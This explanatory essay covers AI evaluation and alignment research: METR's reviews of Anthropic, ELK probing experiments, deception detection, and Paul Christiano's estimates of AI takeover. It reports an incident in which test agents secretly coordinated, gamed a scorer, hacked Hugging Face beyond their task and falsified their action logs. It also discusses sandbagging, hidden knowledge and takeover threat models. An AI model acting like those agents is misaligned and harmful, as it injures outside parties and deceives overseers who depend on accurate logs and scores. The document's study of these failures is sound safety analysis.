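Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. If the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, they would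 probably have rejected its conclusion. They accepted it because of METR's own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

The review shows what an outside evaluator can add, since a reader who saw only the shared conclusion would not have learned how weak the case for it was. But some of the other evidence supporting the conclusion is also weak. Companies may not announce that a model has automated part of their research, so the absence of public reports will become less reassuring as models improve.

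METR's reviewers have seen material that the public has not. In 2025 Anthropic gave them both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic and its own measurements of the model. Reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report followed in October and November.

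### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how this happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

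OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They worked together on a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

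The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All of these falsifications were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more careful ones. This is a serious problem for evaluators, who depend on such records to know what a model did, even though the agents were apparently trying to fool a program and not people.

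The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR described them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. The researchers would try to determine what motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. Barnes's team could set these questions aside in 2023 because the models were too weak for the answers to matter.

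### What a failed attempt can prove

Evaluations may make people feel safer than they should. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it did not try. Barnes said in 2024 that evaluators had no good evidence of upper limits on what a model could do. Models seemed superhuman in many ways, and she suspected that people were using only a small part of their ability.

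Barnes had an idea for a stronger test, in which evaluators would collect examples of a decision that a dangerous task requires, such as when to give up on a strategy, and train the model on them. If the model still could not learn to make the decision well, they could be more confident that it would fail at the whole task. Training would also make it hard for a model to hide an ability on purpose, since it would have to resist the training to keep failing. But Barnes found that, with enough data, models mostly learn to make such decisions about as well as people do, so the method is better at revealing abilities than at ruling them out.

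In January 2025 METR argued that testing models just before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since it happened during a test and the main model involved was an internal one that the public had never used.

METR's defence is that its reports state their limits, and it has said it never meant to claim to have audited a model. Its reports support this. The 2023 paper on autonomous tasks gives its main limitation in the abstract, and METR itself issued the warnings about time horizons. Careful wording doesn't prevent a company from citing a test as proof of safety, but without tests, people would have to rely on the company's word or on guesses about what its models can do. The objection is strongest where a company's promises apply only after a model crosses a threshold, because a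 test that fails to detect the relevant ability then allows the company to carry on as before.

### Access on the developers' terms

METR can examine unreleased models and internal records only if companies let it. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier misbehaviour during training, the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own report covered what happened before and after the attack, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it in advance and had no mandate to check it.

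In the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the investigators again if it disliked what they wrote. The reader praised their work but wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary. Others objected that the investigators had relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read most of the records. In one case, an AI analyst described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive.

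Some of these objections have answers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The investigators had planned to spend two days at the company, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records of individual agents. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR's review of Anthropic also shows that METR will publicly criticise a company that gives it access.

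Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Their statement about redactions makes it harder for a company to hide an inconvenient finding, but it can't help with questions the company never allowed them to investigate. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Barnes's original plan ended with governments making standards mandatory, and such a law could give investigators the right to investigate such questions.

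## How likely the hard case is: experiments and estimates

ARC argued in its 2021 report on ELK that training might produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator, but the report contained no experiments. Other researchers have since found in experiments that they could often read a language model's knowledge from its activations even when its answers were false. However, they tested their methods on questions whose answers they already knew. Nobody has measured how likely the hard case is, so anyone deciding how much effort to spend on it has to rely partly on estimates.

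### Searching for the truth without labels

In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), does not train on correct answers, so people's mistakes in labelling can't mislead it. The researchers turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe, a simple function that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true, to make this loss as small as possible:

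$$L = \big(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\big)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and the first term penalises the probe if they don't. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

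Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. When the researchers misled one model with a prompt full of wrong answers, its accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points, but the probe's hardly changed.

However, other properties besides truth are consistent in this way. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (December 2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to film reviews at random, the probe often learned to detect which word was present. When they added the opinion of a fictional Alice, it often detected her opinion of the film instead of whether the review was positive. This simple experiment produced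 the kind of confusion between the truth and somebody's belief that ARC had feared.

### Models that give false answers on cue

Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI used some correct labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, also from December 2023. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. This resembles the diamond-in-the-vault problem, because the probe learns from cases people can trust and has to work where the model's output is false.

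The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the models' scores in truthful and untruthful contexts. For instance, if a model scored 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, the probe would score 0.89 on Bob's questions. When Bob's questions were also harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent of the difference.

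In August 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published a closer imitation of ARC's problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example in their four text datasets came with several measurements of whether an event had happened, and one dataset involved diamonds in a vault. If all the measurements were positive, either the event had happened or someone had tampered with the measurements. The detectors could learn from trusted examples without tampering, then had to distinguish the two cases in harder examples. The best methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but stayed below the highest possible score.

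### Hidden facts, secrets and confessions

Experiments in 2025 used more capable models. In *Inside-Out*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues compared the facts three open models could express with the facts a probe could find inside them. They measured knowledge by how often a method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe found 40 per cent more knowledge on average. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above all the others, yet the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts. The result shows that asking a model a question may not bring out everything it knows, although these models were not hiding answers on purpose.

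*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, examined whether probes can detect deliberate deception. The researchers trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them when a 70-billion-parameter model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too unreliable for a robust defence.

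One reason for their caution is that deceptive responses may be rare. If ten in a million responses were deceptive, the probe would probably flag all or nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. People would then have to pick out the deceptive responses from everything flagged.

*Liars' Bench*, a later collection of more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses, gave less favourable results. Existing detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially those that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. Other methods sometimes work better than reading activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In at least two of their three settings, the most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's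 answer and let the model finish it.

OpenAI tried training for honesty directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, its researchers had a version of GPT-5 answer a question and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. However, another model judged whether the confessions were honest, so if a model breaks a rule in a way the judge can't detect, a false confession may receive as much reward as a true one.

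### A good average and a bad exception

These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view of today's models. For many facts, a simple probe is enough to find the truth inside a model, whereas ARC had worried that a model's concepts might be so alien that this would take an enormous translator. The models learned from human writing, so it makes sense that they represent many of the things people talk about.

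But a high average does not rule out ARC's worst case. Suppose a probe judges 10,000 statements and gets only ten wrong, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. If those ten concern tampering that no human would understand, the probe fails on the questions that matter. The researchers could not include such cases, because they needed to know the right answers to grade the probe. Researchers can partly make up for this by training a probe on easy questions and testing it on harder ones, but people still have to be able to check the harder ones.

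If the search in ARC's vault example selected plans partly by whether a probe approved them, it might find the rare plans that the probe gets wrong. Testing a probe on a fixed set of statements doesn't show how accurate it would be on the plans such a search finds. The experiments are therefore evidence that the hard case is less likely for current models, but they don't show how quickly it becomes more likely as models learn things that people don't know.

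### What Christiano thought the odds were

Christiano's research assumes the worst case, but his estimates have never treated it as certain. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting disaster. Christiano agreed that powerful AI had "a good chance" of permanently disempowering humanity, but gave no number. He objected to Yudkowsky's confidence, arguing that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is" and that MIRI's failure to solve parts of it was weak evidence of its difficulty.

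Christiano gave reasons why alignment might be easier than Yudkowsky believed. People have to get alignment right the first time they build an AI that could take over, but they can learn from many failures before then. Developers can keep training a model as it becomes more intelligent, so its good behaviour does not have to survive one huge increase in intelligence. Checking research is also usually much easier than doing it. One commenter accepted the point about gradual training but thought the dangerous change was from cooperation to betrayal. A model might betray people only once it was confident of winning, so developers would have no earlier examples of betrayal to train on.

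Christiano wrote that his research dealt with cases where almost every factor goes wrong, but that much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases. This explains how he could work on methods for an alien, deceptive model while estimating the probability of takeover at well below 50%.

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probability estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turned into diagrams. He gave a 15 per cent chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, and a further 7 per cent chance that the systems humans build would remain under control but build smarter ones that take over, for a total of 22 per cent. His broadest estimate was a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It consists of the 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for most people dying in other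 ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia.

These estimates were rough, and Christiano warned that he might answer the same question with 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. Only the 15 per cent estimate was closely related to his work, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that. He also thought the risk depended heavily on whether people tried to avoid a takeover, and he put the chance of one by human-built systems at about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to do so.

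| Date | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI systems that humans build take over | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 15% |
| 2023 | Any AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| 2023 | Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 20% |
| 2023 | AI systems that humans build take over | No effort to prevent it | About 50% |
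| August 2026 | Existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman | None stated | 20–30% |
| August 2026 | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its work obsolete | None stated | About 10% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Realistic policy responses | "High risk", no number |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |
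| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

He has given other estimates in interviews. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes him as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which "many" or most people die. This covers only some takeovers, because he thinks AI systems might take over and let people live.

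The November figures come from the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, and an interview at around the same time. In the lectures, Christiano stressed that he had no quantitative model behind his numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog summary of the interview, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that would slow them down.

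The rows of the table describe different events, so they do not show the risk rising or falling. Of the two estimates of about 50 per cent, the first assumes that nobody tries to prevent a takeover, and the second assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest route. The 20 to 30 per cent from August is not a probability of takeover, and Christiano said that its similarity to his overall estimate of takeover was partly a coincidence. Developers might cause a takeover by applying adequate methods badly, or someone might prevent one by replacing methods that break down.

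He did say that he had changed his mind about timing. In a 2022 comment he guessed that the chance of a technological singularity (extremely rapid, AI-driven change) was 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Patel gives the same figures in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In November 2026 Christiano said his most obvious mistake had been to expect much slower progress. He was particularly struck by how well AI systems did research in mathematics and computer science, and by evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. Faster progress can make a takeover more likely even if alignment is no harder than he thought, because people have less time to notice and correct failures.

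### How he reads the incidents of 2026

By September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Part of his reasoning is that when developers punish a model for bad behaviour, such as cheating on a test to get a high score, it can learn either to stop or to avoid detection. He thinks the last few years have made the second outcome look more likely.

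If a capable model aims for a high score and no penalty, the safest way to cheat may be to prevent people from discovering the cheating or regaining control afterwards. Christiano argues that a takeover could therefore begin as an attempt to cheat, without any ambition to rule the world. He considers a deceptively aligned model with ambitious real-world goals even more dangerous, because further training might make it more capable without correcting those goals.

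This is why he considers the agents that broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass a test so important. According to Wiblin's account of the lectures, he thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to take full control. BetaKit reports that he called the harm from such incidents "very small-scale" but thought similar behaviour by much more powerful systems might cause irreversible harm.

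The incident shows that present-day models will attack outside targets to improve a score, which critics of this argument could once have called speculative. It is weaker evidence that cheating would lead to takeover. On thezvi, Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's concern, listed several ways a cheating model might stop short of that. It might get its reward and stop seeking further control, decide that the risks were too great, or be caught while people could still stop it. Christiano answers that very powerful models would have a reason to prevent people from catching them and might be able to do so. No one yet knows how capable a model would have to be to succeed.

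### The arithmetic of a backup plan

Christiano returned to ARC even though he thinks existing methods will probably not fail. He sees the organisation's work as a backup plan. If existing methods fail, he expects that people could delay superhuman AI by months or years, but probably not by four years. That period would be chaotic, with people busy dealing with immediate threats, and AI systems might produce research that looked good but was hard to trust. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

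Christiano doubts that researchers will learn more by waiting to see how existing methods fail. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government could behave much like the models that attacked Hugging Face, but be more capable. Such an attempt might not teach researchers anything new about how to prevent one.

He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years, including some smaller benefits, might reduce the risk of takeover by "a couple percent" of the original risk, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of success, but did not say exactly how he got from that chance to the estimated reduction. The calculation below fills in the missing steps with illustrative numbers.

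| Step | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of takeover | 20 percentage points | Christiano's example |
| Part of that risk from existing methods breaking down | 12 points | Illustrative |
| Risk that ARC's success would remove | Two-thirds of the 12, or 8 points | Illustrative |
| Reduction after allowing for ARC's chance of success | 10% of the 8, or 0.8 points | Christiano's estimate |
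| Reduction due to ARC's work over the next few years | Half of the 0.8, or 0.4 points | Illustrative |
| Remaining risk | 19.6% | 20 minus 0.4 |

The 12 points would follow, for example, if existing methods broke down 24 per cent of the time and half of those breakdowns led to a takeover. The other 8 points would come from developers applying adequate methods badly, and the calculation assumes that ARC's work would not help in those cases. It also assumes that ARC is equally likely to succeed whether or not existing methods break down, and it leaves out the smaller benefits that Christiano counted.

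The estimate is sensitive to the unstated factors. If only 3 of the 20 points came from existing methods breaking down, the estimated reduction would be 0.1 points. If instead only ARC's chance of success changed, from 10 per cent to 1, it would be 0.04 points. Matolcsi, who put that chance at about zero, would expect almost no benefit by this route. Most of the estimate therefore depends on ARC's second bet, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. Christiano thinks that bet is more likely to fail than succeed.

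He reasoned similarly in an earlier interview with AI Impacts. He imagined that good work by the whole field might cut a risk of 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and that one more person could contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That would reduce the risk by one in 20,000, which he considered "a good deal". By comparison, 0.4 percentage points is one in 250, a very large effect to claim for an organisation with five full-time researchers.

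The calculation also doesn't show that ARC is the best place to work. In a reply to a commenter, Christiano acknowledged one of the main arguments against it. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers implement them poorly. Someone who believes this has a good reason to work on how companies apply those methods instead of joining ARC. Christiano's case for ARC is that few people work on replacements for existing methods, and that ARC's approach is specific enough that its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if it is failing.

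### Researchers who think current methods will be enough

Some researchers think such a backup plan is unnecessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published before the incidents of summer 2026, describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects current strategies to be enough and left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

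One of their reasons is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so understand human values better than many researchers once expected. An AI that learned only by trial and error in a simulated world might not have understood them at all. Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can learn from many failures, because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to overcome everyone else. Models are very expensive to build, and he thinks their abilities have improved smoothly.

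The first argument is stronger evidence that a model can understand what people want than that it will act accordingly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that the attack was unethical and took part anyway. The second argument depends on how fast AI improves. Developers can correct many mistakes if they have several years of moderately dangerous models, but they may have time to correct only a few if Christiano is right that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

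Some researchers who are optimistic about current work doubt that it will carry over to much stronger systems. Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for supervising AI with other AI had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break down with very superhuman models. He has estimated that political will, international coordination and much more safety work could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. His view is closer to Christiano's than to Garriga-Alonso's, since he and Christiano both think the outcome depends heavily on how carefully people proceed.

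### A critic who thinks current methods already fail

A commenter on Christiano's August essay raised the opposite objection. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, yet his estimate implied a 70 to 80 per cent chance that existing methods would last until AI is broadly superhuman. The commenter did not see how methods that do not align today's models could be expected to align much stronger ones.

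Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that definition, a model can lie, cheat on tests and even break into a company while the methods still work. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it also means his estimate of 70 to 80 per cent is little reassurance, because models could do serious harm even if the methods last.

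The commenter accepted the clarification but had another objection. Christiano's August essay had described most alignment research as an effort to understand how training generalises, prevent malicious behaviour or detect misalignment. The commenter thought most of it was ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely connected with good behaviour. Companies had invested very different amounts in alignment, yet as far as the commenter could tell, their models had caused security incidents at roughly similar rates. The commenter also pointed out that developers had supervised their models so poorly that they took weeks to notice attacks on outside companies.

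Christiano replied that he counted such training among existing methods, along with teaching a model from documents about how it should behave and using another model to monitor what it does. He thought it was more likely to help than the commenter did, but didn't think the disagreement was worth pursuing there. The commenter still thought the case for relying on it with superintelligent systems was very weak, but did not rule it out.

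The commenter gave no figures to show that incident rates are similar despite large differences in investment. Similar rates would be good evidence that current alignment work has little effect, but a fair comparison would have to account for how capable each model was, what tests it faced and how thoroughly its developer looked for incidents. The slow detection is better documented, but it supports Christiano's concern about poor implementation as much as the commenter's view that the methods themselves do not work, because a company that barely monitors its models has not given monitoring a proper test.
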